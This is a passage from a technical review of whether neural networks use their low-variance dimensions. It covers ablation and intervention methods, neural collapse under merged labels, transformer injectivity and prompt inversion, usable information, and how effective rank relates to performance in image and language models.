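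In those runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deleting the markers for the start and end of phrases lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for random deletions. So a distinction that a model doesn't use in one setting can be slightly useful in another.

The size of such effects depends heavily on the deletion method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the experiments and found that random deletions did more damage than targeted ones in two of them. For fine-grained part of speech, the original procedure required 765 deletions in a space of 768 dimensions, which removed nearly all of the representation. A gentler method, which removes one direction per class, needed only 45. Removing those 45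 directions reduced accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. With this method, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 7 points instead of the original 32. BERT still appears to use part of speech, but much of the original damage probably came from removing other information along with it.

Changes to the same number of directions can differ in size, so Xu compared changes of equal length. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a similar control for whole blocks of image classifiers. They shuffled the coordinates of the change that an ablation makes to a block's output, which kept its length but meant it no longer matched what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average effects of real and shuffled changes on accuracy differed by less than 0.05 percentage points.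 In DeiT-Small, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did, so the comparison can detect a block whose content matters.

In a layer where most dimensions have little variance, a direction drawn uniformly at random lies mostly in those dimensions. A test that uses such directions as a baseline for unused dimensions would therefore largely compare unused dimensions with each other. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes alternatives that follow the spread of the real activations, such as the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as those activations.

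Interventions can also create vectors that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with four coordinates feeding three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. A positive total means class A. The third unit's input is

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

which is zero or negative for every natural vector in the example, so the unit is always silent. To turn class B into class A, Grant and colleagues add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output nothing. The network answers A, as the experimenter expected, but by a route that it never takes on real inputs. Grant and colleagues also show that a change can be harmless in one context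 and alter the answer in another.

This danger is greatest for unused dimensions, because natural vectors vary little along them. A network may have strong reactions to activity there that natural vectors never trigger. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such reactions in four language models by adding units that stay silent on every test prompt. Half of the units responded to directions of very low variance. They then trained interventions to switch a model's answer between "he" and "she". When the planted activity was visible in individual neurons, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect from it. Distance from the nearest natural vectors was worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on planted units.

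In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range, which suggests that such reliance is rare in those models. But the figure was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, and the check can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. Ablation shrinks a direction that already varies little, which departs less from natural activity than adding a large signal to it, so ablation is the safer test for unused dimensions.

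An ablation can also fail to reveal a distinction that the network uses. Suppose a variant of Network 4 produced (A, 0.01B, 0.01B) and could compute B from either copy. Removing one copy would change nothing, so each would look expendable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model that changing any one of several such copies can flip a decision even though removing any one of them does not. Kousar and Zia similarly found in practice that removing all of a model's blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Low-variance directions therefore need testing in groups as well as one at a time.

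### Rare inputs

A direction can have low variance because its values are always small or because they are almost always zero. A coordinate that is +1 or −1 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a variance of 0.0001, the same as one that is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability on every input. A sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing every input where the first coordinate is active. Even in a very large sample, if ablating that coordinate made the network guess at random between two answers on those inputs, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points.

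A better test is to ablate a direction on the inputs with the most extreme values along it and report the full range of effects, since a mean or median alone can be misleading. In Xu's experiments, the bottom band's average effect on predictions was far larger than random, but its effect was larger than random in only 47 to 68% of passages.

### Tests that require retraining

Retraining can separate wasted capacity from ignored distinctions, but it changes more than one thing at a time. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 600 hidden units to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of units, but a probe detected the "c" less reliably in smaller networks. Wide layers may therefore use some of their capacity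 to represent distinctions that the task does not require. This could explain part of the long tail that Jha and Reagen found in wider language models, though Ravichander and colleagues did not measure variance.

Tests that use finer labels have a different problem, because the network may never have lost the distinction those labels require. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, recovered ten classes with about 93% accuracy from a network trained with those classes merged into five. Tests of relearning speed require a comparison network whose training data never contained the distinction. Both networks should start from the same pretrained parts, since otherwise a quick recovery may reflect what those parts already contained.

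## Whether an ignored distinction is erased or only made small

If a network makes an ignored distinction small rather than erasing it, a new classifier or further training can recover it. Some of the best evidence on which happens comes from image classifiers whose training labels group different kinds of picture together. For language models, a mathematical proof also seems to rule out erasure altogether, but it doesn't show how small the remaining differences are.

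### Ten classes behind five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on only the five merged labels. They paired the classes by index number, which is arbitrary, so airplanes shared a label with dogs.

Throughout training, they measured the average squared distance between the last-layer vectors of each pair of original classes. The vectors first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. After the network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures, the clusters drew together in pairs, and the usual measures of neural collapse confirmed an arrangement of five. But the paired clusters did not fully merge. At the end of training, the vectors of two airplanes were still closer together on average than those of an airplane and a dog, and the two groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs (passes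 through the training data).

Yang and colleagues then tried to rebuild the ten classes from the vectors alone. They took the vectors for one label at a time and flattened them into a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. A clustering algorithm split each flattened set in two. They trained a linear classifier on the original vectors, using the ten resulting groups as labels. Because the groups had no names, Yang and colleagues tried the possible ways of matching groups to classes and reported the accuracy of the best match. The classifier was right on more than 93% of test pictures, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

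The distinction between airplanes and dogs was therefore faint at the end of training but not erased. t-SNE adjusts to the local spacing of the points, so it can find a gap even if it is tiny compared with the distances between labels. But the procedure relies on knowing that each label combines exactly two groups. It also doesn't show whether the network's output still depended on the gap; testing that would require an ablation.

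The odd pairings may explain why the network separated ten classes. Airplanes and dogs share little that sets them apart from the other eight classes, so the network probably has to recognize each kind of picture before it can give both the same label. In that case, it first distinguishes the ten classes and then groups them into five, and some of the ten-way distinction remains in the last layer.

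Yang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and four clusters of artificial data, two per label. According to their equations, a neuron's response z to the centre of a cluster grows at a rate roughly proportional to z² while z is small. If a neuron starts out slightly more responsive to one cluster, its response to that cluster therefore grows faster than its response to the others. After training, two inputs from the same cluster have much closer hidden vectors than two inputs from different clusters with the same label. The proof requires data with far more dimensions than examples. It also leaves out weight decay, so it can't show whether penalising large weights would eventually erase the difference between clusters with the same label.

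Even 1,000 epochs may be too few to show whether an ignored distinction is erased or only made small. Yang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. At those settings, a weight that receives no gradient from the data halves in about 14,000 steps. If the learning rate later falls a hundredfold, as it does in many schedules, halving takes about 1.4 million steps. Training for 1,000 epochs in batches of 128 pictures takes only about 390,000 steps. These figures are a rough guide, because ResNet-18 also normalizes its activations, which changes what weight decay does. Yang and colleagues claim only that the structure survives a normal amount of training.

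### Classes that look alike

Merging similar classes gave a different result. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only the labels of its 20 official families, each of which contains five of the hundred classes. In the t-SNE plots, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When they merged the classes into 20 random groups instead, the original classes were much easier to tell apart.

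A t-SNE plot that mixes crabs with lobsters does not establish that the network has erased the difference, because the two may still differ along a direction that the plot does not show. The mixing does fit the view that training drops or never learns what the labels don't require, since a network that only has to recognize small vehicles has little need to learn what separates a bicycle from a motorcycle.

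The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture, and some combinations of learning rate and weight decay left more of it than others. All these experiments used small images and one kind of task.

Direct replications from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The nearest parallel is *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms to their taxonomic names. Differences in appearance within a species remained in the model's vectors, in directions perpendicular to those that separate species. However, the model did not undergo neural collapse, so this result does not show that distinctions survive collapse. Its training covered some 952,000 classes, far more than the usual theory of collapse allows for, and the pictures gathered around the text vectors of the names, which already reflect which species are related.

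### A proof that nothing is erased

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. In these models, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. The model uses that vector to predict what comes next. They prove that when the model's starting weights are random, any two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

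The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and asks for which weights θ their last-token vectors r would be identical. That happens wherever

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² = 0

The components of a typical transformer are real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives their exact value near any point, and so h is real-analytic too. An analytic function that is zero throughout any region, however small, is zero everywhere, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights where the two vectors differ. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position. The weights that cause a collision therefore take up no volume, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on them. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability that any pair of them collides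 is also zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent, which is an analytic function of the weights, can stretch and bend regions of the weight space but can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set with zero volume. Collisions therefore still have probability zero after any fixed number of training steps.

An example with two inputs and one weight shows why smoothness matters. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight θ and applies an activation function, and the inputs are 1 and 2. With ReLU, which is not analytic, every negative θ turns both inputs into zero, so half of all possible weights erase the distinction. With GELU, a smooth function used in many language models, the two outputs are equal only when θ is 0 or about −0.51, and a randomly drawn weight will be neither.

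The guarantee can have little practical value. In the same example, at θ = −5, the GELU outputs differ by only 0.0000014, so a later layer would have to magnify the difference several hundred thousand times to make much use of it.

### Collisions in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and other sources and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two vectors as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no such pair in any of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last, though another table in the paper lists the last figure as 1.274. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary.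 This produced over 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, points out that even the second test is far from exhaustive and that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It adds that collisions would have been surprising anyway, since the model maps a finite set of prompts into a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Two vectors collide only if they agree in every dimension. A question and a statement usually differ in many other ways, so a difference between their vectors is very weak evidence that the model represents the distinction between questions and statements.

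A more detailed qualification comes from von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. If the two closest vectors in a set are a distance m apart, no two vectors will merge as long as each moves by less than m/2, while a larger change can merge the closest pair. Rounding is one such change. If it moves each coordinate to the nearest multiple of δ, a vector with d coordinates moves by at most δ√d/2, so rounding is certain to be safe when

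δ < m/√d

Von Strauss rounded stored vectors from several Llama and Qwen models. He found no collisions at the models' ordinary 16-bit precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

The 4-bit test was deliberately crude. It used one δ for a whole layer, based on the largest number in that layer. If that number is 100, δ is about 13, and every coordinate between −6.6 and 6.6 becomes zero. Language models often have a few very large values, so this scheme can erase differences that a finer one would preserve. Nikolaou and colleagues instead stored the weights of several models in 4 bits and found no collisions.

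Rounding at ordinary precision can also erase a faint distinction. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just below 8 are about 0.03 apart and those just above it are about 0.06 apart. If a distinction shifts a coordinate from 7.99 to 8.01, both values round to 8 and that coordinate no longer carries the distinction. A shift of the same size from −0.01 to 0.01 would survive, because the format spaces small numbers more closely. Whether rounding erases a faint distinction therefore depends partly on the size of whatever else is stored in the same coordinates.

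Rounding also weakens the claim about training. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover low-precision updates or clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of the gradients or weights. Real training may still avoid collisions, and his measurements on a small GPT-2 showed no drift towards them.

### Recovering a prompt

If every prompt has its own vector, it should be possible to work backwards from vectors to prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and searches for the second, and so on. It recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

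Having a vector for every position makes the search manageable. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tries. With only the last token's vector, an exhaustive search could take about 10⁹⁴ tries. The theorem guarantees that only one prompt will match, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of finding it to future work.

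Even with every position available, recovering the text depends on how much searching is done. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2. An optimizer adjusts a trial vector for each token, and the search then checks the nearest real tokens. This recovered 35% of ten-token web prompts exactly with up to 600 optimization steps and 100 candidates per token, 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The vectors contained the same information each time, so a failed recovery showed only that the search had stopped too soon.

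### Usable information

Mutual information treats a distinction that any decoder can read at a glance the same as one that only an astronomically long search could find. Yilun Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that separates the two. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied the unembedding.) They begin by choosing a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that a representation R holds about a distinction Y is

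I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can achieve when predicting Y from R, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any decoder in the family can achieve without R. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct value of Y. If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

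In the earlier example, a coordinate equals 0.01B, where B is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the decoders are logistic classifiers, which multiply the coordinate by a weight and convert the result into a probability, and their weights cannot exceed some limit. The ordinary mutual information between the coordinate and B is 1 bit whatever the limit, because the coordinate determines B.

| Largest weight allowed | Probability given to the right value of B | Usable information |
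|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.07 bits |
| 100 | 73% | 0.55 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1.00 bits |

So whether a distinction is effectively gone depends on the decoder. An erased distinction has no usable information for any family of decoders, while a faint one may have nearly the full amount for a decoder with large weights and almost none for one with small weights. To learn what a network could use, the natural choice is the family of functions that its later layers could compute with weights of a realistic size. A distinction with plenty of usable information for that family may still be disconnected, because the later layers may not use everything they could.

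*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) comes close to measuring this for whole prompts. Badger froze small transformers and trained a decoder to reproduce 512 tokens of text from only the last token's final vector. Some transformers had been trained to predict the next token, some had been trained to reproduce their input, and some were untrained.

| Training of the frozen model | Decoder's loss per token, in nats | Tokens recovered |
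|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 4.7% |
| Predicting the next token | 6.21 | 5.0% |
| Reproducing the input | 2.94 | 33.5% |

H_V(Y) is the same in every row because the type of decoder and the text are the same, so if training found a nearly optimal decoder each time, the differences in loss equal the differences in usable information. By this measure, learning to predict the next token added about 0.4 nats per token, and learning to reproduce the input added 3.7. Under the theorem's assumptions, all three kinds of model would give every prompt its own vector, so injectivity cannot explain the difference.

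Larger models did little better on long texts. Badger's decoder recovered 35% of tokens from a Llama model with a billion parameters when the text was 16 tokens long, but 5% when it was 512. He limited the decoder's training to about 96 hours on one V100, an older graphics processor, and a bigger decoder or more training might recover more. He argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make the model store the rest in a form that is easy to read.

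### When a lost distinction can come back

If a layer really has erased a distinction, later layers cannot restore it from that layer's output. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If Y is a distinction in the input, T is a layer's output, and the network computes T′ from T alone, then

I(T′;Y) ≤ I(T;Y)

For example, if questions and statements produced exactly the same vectors at some layer, everything computed from those vectors would be the same too.

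Yilun Xu and colleagues point out that this rule does not hold for usable information. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, A and B, each +1 or −1 independently. A linear classifier cannot determine from them whether A and B are equal, but it can if the next layer computes the product AB. So when a linear probe fails at one layer and succeeds at the next, the first layer already contained the distinction in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

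In a transformer, attention makes the rule harder to apply. Take the prompt "Anna lent Ben her bike, and the next day he gave it back to". At the start, the vector for the last word, "to", depends only on that word and its position, so it would be the same if the prompt named Maria instead of Anna. An attention head can later copy the name from the beginning of the sentence. This increases the information at that one position, but the rule still holds for all the positions in the layer together. A vector could also lose the name in one layer and get it back in a later one, if an earlier position still had it.

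In a network with residual connections, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a distinction missing from that output can still reach the next block. The low effective rank of attention outputs therefore doesn't show that the model has lost what those outputs leave out. A block can still remove a distinction, though, if its output cancels the part of the stream that carries it.

To show that a transformer has erased a distinction partway through, a researcher would have to rule out any trace of that distinction in the residual stream across all the positions that later layers can read. A failed probe on one token's vector is much weaker evidence. The last layer of ResNet-18 is a simpler case because the final classifier reads only a single vector for each picture. If the airplanes and dogs had merged completely there, no new classifier trained on those vectors could have separated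 them.

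## Whether low rank harms performance

If unused dimensions are wasted capacity, networks that use more of their dimensions should perform better, and raising the rank should help. Rank and performance often rise together, but most of the comparisons also vary something else, such as the network's size or training method, and that could be what improves performance.

### Rank as a predictor of accuracy

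People who train image models without labels have no test score for comparing training settings. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the settings that give the highest effective rank. They trained models with five methods, including SimCLR, and computed the entropy rank of the projector's output from its singular values. They then tested how well a linear classifier could sort pictures using the representation fed into the projector.

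Garrido and colleagues found that among models trained with the same method, higher rank usually went with higher accuracy, even on kinds of pictures the models had not seen in training. When they chose settings by rank alone, accuracy was on average within half a percentage point of what they got when they used ImageNet's labels to choose. They describe high rank as necessary for good performance but not sufficient. On photographs of cars, for instance, the best model from one method did not have the highest rank. They also warn against comparing models trained with different methods.

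Garrido and colleagues base part of their case on mathematics. A linear classifier can raise the rank of its input by at most one, and only if it adds a constant. If a model's vectors span only 20 dimensions, the scores for a hundred classes span at most 21, which limits how well the classifier can fit its training labels. This limit applies to the ordinary rank, not the effective rank, and stops mattering once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Their experiments varied rank through settings such as the learning rate and the weights of different parts of the objective. These settings also affect what a model learns, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of rank.

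*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families. After controlling for the number of parameters, the participation ratio of the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.67 on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images. The comparison controlled for nothing else, although the families differ in design and often in training. Networks within a family also resemble each other, so the 52 classifiers are not independent cases.

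Yadav also found that the more a network reduced its participation ratio between its first and last layers, the more accurate it tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.7 after the same control. This seems to conflict with Yadav's other result, but both can hold if accurate networks have much higher-dimensional early layers and lose only part of that dimensionality by the last layer.

Yadav also trained 11 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The most accurate, at 95.3%, had a participation ratio of 4.2 in its last layer, and the least accurate, at 84.0%, had 1.9. A fully collapsed classifier for ten classes would have a ratio of 9. The better networks may therefore have had a higher rank simply because they separated the ten classes more evenly. This would also be expected if networks learn to ignore everything else.

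Yadav argues that the relationship is causal, because adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy, while keeping only the principal directions that hold 95% of the variance lowered it by just 0.03 percentage points on average. Neither result shows that low rank harms performance. Noise destroys information, and noise spread evenly over all directions raises the participation ratio. Dropping the low-variance directions lowers the rank, but accuracy barely changed.

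Rank can also matter when the amount of information stays the same. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) analyses a linear decoder with a penalty on large weights. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction i, θᵢ the strength with which the target depends on that direction, and μ the penalty. If the directions vary independently, the error that the penalty causes is

Σ θᵢ² (μ / (λᵢ + μ))²

Suppose the penalty μ is 1 and the variances of two directions change from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8. The entropy rank, computed from eigenvalues, rises from 1.38 to 1.96. With a θ of 1, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.31 if the target depends only on the weaker direction, and rises from 0.13 to 0.21 if it depends only on the stronger one. A decoder without the penalty would make no error in any of these cases. Raising the rank therefore makes faint distinctions easier to read and prominent ones slightly harder,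 so whether it helps depends on which distinctions the task needs.

### Small models that get worse late in training

Researchers have also linked low rank to a decline in the performance of smaller Pythia language models near the end of training. Pythia-160M answered 79.6% of SciQ questions correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found this decline, known as saturation, in models with up to 410 million parameters.

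In the small models, the unembedding's singular values grew steadily more equal during training, until they were nearly uniform. Then the gap between the largest and the rest suddenly widened, and performance dropped at about the same time. In larger models, these values were more stable.

Godey and colleagues attribute this to a limit called the softmax bottleneck. For a model of width d, a table of the logits for every token in every context has a rank of at most d. When good predictions require a table of higher rank, a narrow model cannot reproduce them exactly. To measure the effect, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new unembeddings with the rank capped at various values. Predictions became noticeably worse once the cap fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

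Because the representations stayed fixed, this is good evidence that capping the unembedding's rank too tightly harms performance, but it is not evidence that unused dimensions are harmful. A narrow model whose unembedding has nearly uniform singular values already uses almost all of the unembedding's dimensions, and if Godey and colleagues are right, its problem is having too few.

Kulkarni and colleagues checked whether the degradation also occurs outside the Pythia family. They trained OLMo-14M, which has the same configuration as Pythia-14M except that each layer computes attention and the MLP one after the other instead of side by side. Near the end of training, Pythia-14M's loss rose as the effective rank of its unembedding fell sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M. The models are equally narrow, so narrowness alone can't explain the degradation. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that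 Pythia's side-by-side layout contributes to it.

They also trained an OLMo-14M on 8 billion tokens in small batches. The effective rank of its unembedding fell much lower, but gradually, and its loss did not rise. They conclude that low rank is not enough to cause saturation. This run is weaker evidence than the matched one because the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, and 8 billion may be too few to reach the stage where those models got worse. A sudden drop in rank may also do harm even if a gradual one doesn't.

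### Rank across 108 language models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 models, each with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training.

Models with a higher-rank unembedding usually had a lower loss. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models on each measure, was −0.70, but it shrank to −0.26 when Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and number of tokens explained only 0.3% more of the variation in loss. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

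Unused dimensions concern activations, though, and the final-layer activations showed a different pattern. Their effective rank correlated with loss at +0.77, so models with higher-rank activations did worse. Most of this correlation came from differences in size and training, and with all the settings controlled it was only −0.05. After fine-tuning on Python code, however, models with higher-rank activations had clearly lower loss even with the controls, with a correlation of −0.68. For mathematical web pages, the correlation was −0.31.

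Training settings had a large effect on the unembedding's rank, and they often moved rank and loss in ways that don't match:

| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; a moderate amount helps larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, in a direction that depends on model size |
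| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | Rises | Rises |
| More training text | Rises | Falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the unembedding in the same direction. Training on more text raised the rank and lowered the loss, which helps explain why higher rank is associated with lower loss across the whole set of models. But every model in that comparison trained for the same number of steps, so those that saw more text also had larger batches.

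Controlling for training settings can hide part of the effect of rank. Controlling for batch size does this if larger batches raise the rank and the higher rank then lowers the loss. The weak correlation that remains after controlling for settings therefore doesn't rule out that rank matters. The fourth row of the table is better evidence against a simple link between higher rank and lower loss, because changing one setting raised both the rank and the loss. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their results as observational, and all their models are small.

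*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) gives more support to such measurements. It covers 90 checkpoints of language models trained by several methods that use low-rank weights or updates. Perplexity alone predicted scores on other tasks with a correlation of 0.873, and adding eight features of the models' spectra and loss surfaces raised the correlation to 0.913. Since those features measure more than rank, the improvement doesn't show how much rank contributed.

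### Weight decay and rank

Among the 108 models, those trained with less weight decay had unembeddings of lower rank. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the two-layer example, where weight decay removed weak directions.

The two results may be compatible, because effective rank depends on the sizes of the singular values relative to each other. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, all equal to 1, which gives an entropy rank of 100. If ten of them grow to 20 while the rest stay at 1, the entropy rank falls to about 37, although no direction has become weaker. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly conjecture that, with little weight decay, the unembedding's vectors grow unchecked along a few directions that matter for the task. Stronger decay limits this growth and evens out the updates.

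If that is right, an unembedding with low effective rank can contain as many useful weak directions as one with high effective rank. Its weak directions are small only relative to a few very large ones. In the two-layer example, by contrast, the weak directions vanish completely. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing the small singular values directly, because effective rank also depends on the large ones.

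### Models that fail after quantization

Quantization is a rough test of whether a model depends on small differences. Engineers often use it to save memory by storing a trained model's weights with fewer bits, which rounds each weight to one of a few levels. Kulkarni and colleagues quantized their models with GPTQ, a standard method. Some of the models with 4 million parameters, trained with little weight decay, had performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but they became much worse after quantization.

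One would expect this if useful differences were stored at a small scale. When the largest weight in a group sets the spacing of the levels, a few large weights can cause small weights that mattered to be rounded away. A few large activations had a similar effect when von Strauss rounded the vectors of Llama models.

The evidence that this happened is indirect, because Kulkarni and colleagues did not locate the information that quantization destroyed. GPTQ usually leaves the unembedding at full precision, so the damage may have come from other matrices affected by the same weak weight decay. The link with rank was strong among the 4-million-parameter models but inconsistent among the 75-million-parameter ones, and they report in an appendix that the models least affected by quantization tended to have a lower effective rank. With all training settings controlled, the correlation between rank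 and loss was −0.28 after quantization, about the same as before quantization. Weak weight decay may have caused both the low rank and the sensitivity to quantization.

The result is still relevant to the view that models use their small directions, because these models' failure after quantization suggests that something small was important to their performance, even if its location is unknown. Someone who saw only the scores before quantization could reasonably have concluded that the models didn't need most of their unembedding's directions.

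### Training methods that change the rank

Comparing trained models can't show what would happen if the rank changed. Some training methods change it, and the best studied, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), lowers the rank while improving performance. SAM is designed to find weights where the loss stays low even if they shift slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

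In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowered the rank of features in several kinds of network. They measured rank as the number of principal directions needed to hold 99% of the variance. In one large vision transformer, SAM reduced the rank halfway through the network from 387 to 250. In a ResNet-18, rank kept falling as they increased ρ, the size of SAM's weight perturbation, while test error improved and then got worse, so lower rank accompanied better performance over part of that range.

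In a two-layer ReLU network, they could work out why. Each step of SAM includes a term that lowers the input zⱼ of neuron j by

ηρ (√ℓ / ‖∇f‖) σ(zⱼ) ‖x‖²

Here η is the learning rate, ℓ the loss, ∇f the gradient of the network's output, x the network's input and σ the ReLU function. The term is positive for an active neuron and zero for a silent one, so an active neuron drifts towards silence unless the network needs it to fit the data. In a network of 100 neurons trained to learn a function built from three neurons, SAM left ten active, and the rank fell from 19 to 4. The weights grew larger overall, so SAM does not work by shrinking them as weight decay does.

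Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether low rank itself was helpful, using a model that matches pictures with captions. They trained it without SAM but forced the last layer of each half through a narrow bottleneck, keeping the rest of the training the same. The error on one matching task fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, and the error on the other rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM improved the two tasks by 4.7% and 3.0%. Low rank evidently did not produce SAM's benefit, but it did little harm.

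This comparison is one of the few that change the rank and little else, but it covers only one layer of one model. A tighter limit on rank can reduce accuracy. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) reports 69.5% accuracy for a vision transformer with weight matrices capped at rank 32, compared with 73.4% for the original. The cap also removed about 90% of the parameters, which may account for some of the loss.

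The Muon optimizer usually raises the rank. In ordinary training, most of each update to a weight matrix lies along a few strong directions. Muon makes the singular values of the update nearly equal, so weak directions change about as fast as strong ones. If dimensions stay empty because small singular values grow slowly, as in the linear networks that Jing and colleagues analysed, Muon should help fill them.

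*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports results that fit this prediction. Across ten random seeds, Muon gave flatter weight spectra than Adam, the usual optimizer, and was better at learning rare associations. On the wasted-capacity view, this would be because rare associations need directions that Adam leaves weak. Muon can also raise the rank of activations. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found that, in a network that classifies 3D shapes, the final layer's activations had about twice the effective rank with Muon as with Adam.

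A higher rank does not always improve performance. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In a small language model, Muon kept the rank of the weights higher and reached a lower loss. In a small vision transformer with a matched architecture and training budget, AdamW did better. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) also concludes that rank does not drive the loss, because AdamW "collapses rank and still performs well". But in the same experiments, AdamW ended with a higher rank and a lower loss when the learning rate rose gradually at the start.

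Changing the optimizer changes every step of training, so even a matched comparison of optimizers can't show that rank caused a difference in performance. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares optimizers at equal loss in an idealized model whose representations occupy only two dimensions. It proves that Muon gives the highest effective rank and the largest margin, which is the gap between the right class's score and the highest score among the other classes. But both the rank and the margin follow from how evenly the representation uses its two dimensions, so the proof doesn't show that a higher rank produces a larger margin.

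### The most compressed layers

Comparing the layers of a single model avoids differences in training, because all the layers were trained together. The entropy of the spectrum for a single text usually falls towards the middle of a language model and rises again later. Skean and colleagues (2025) argued that the low-entropy middle layers hold the best representations, which, if true, would make low rank a sign of quality.

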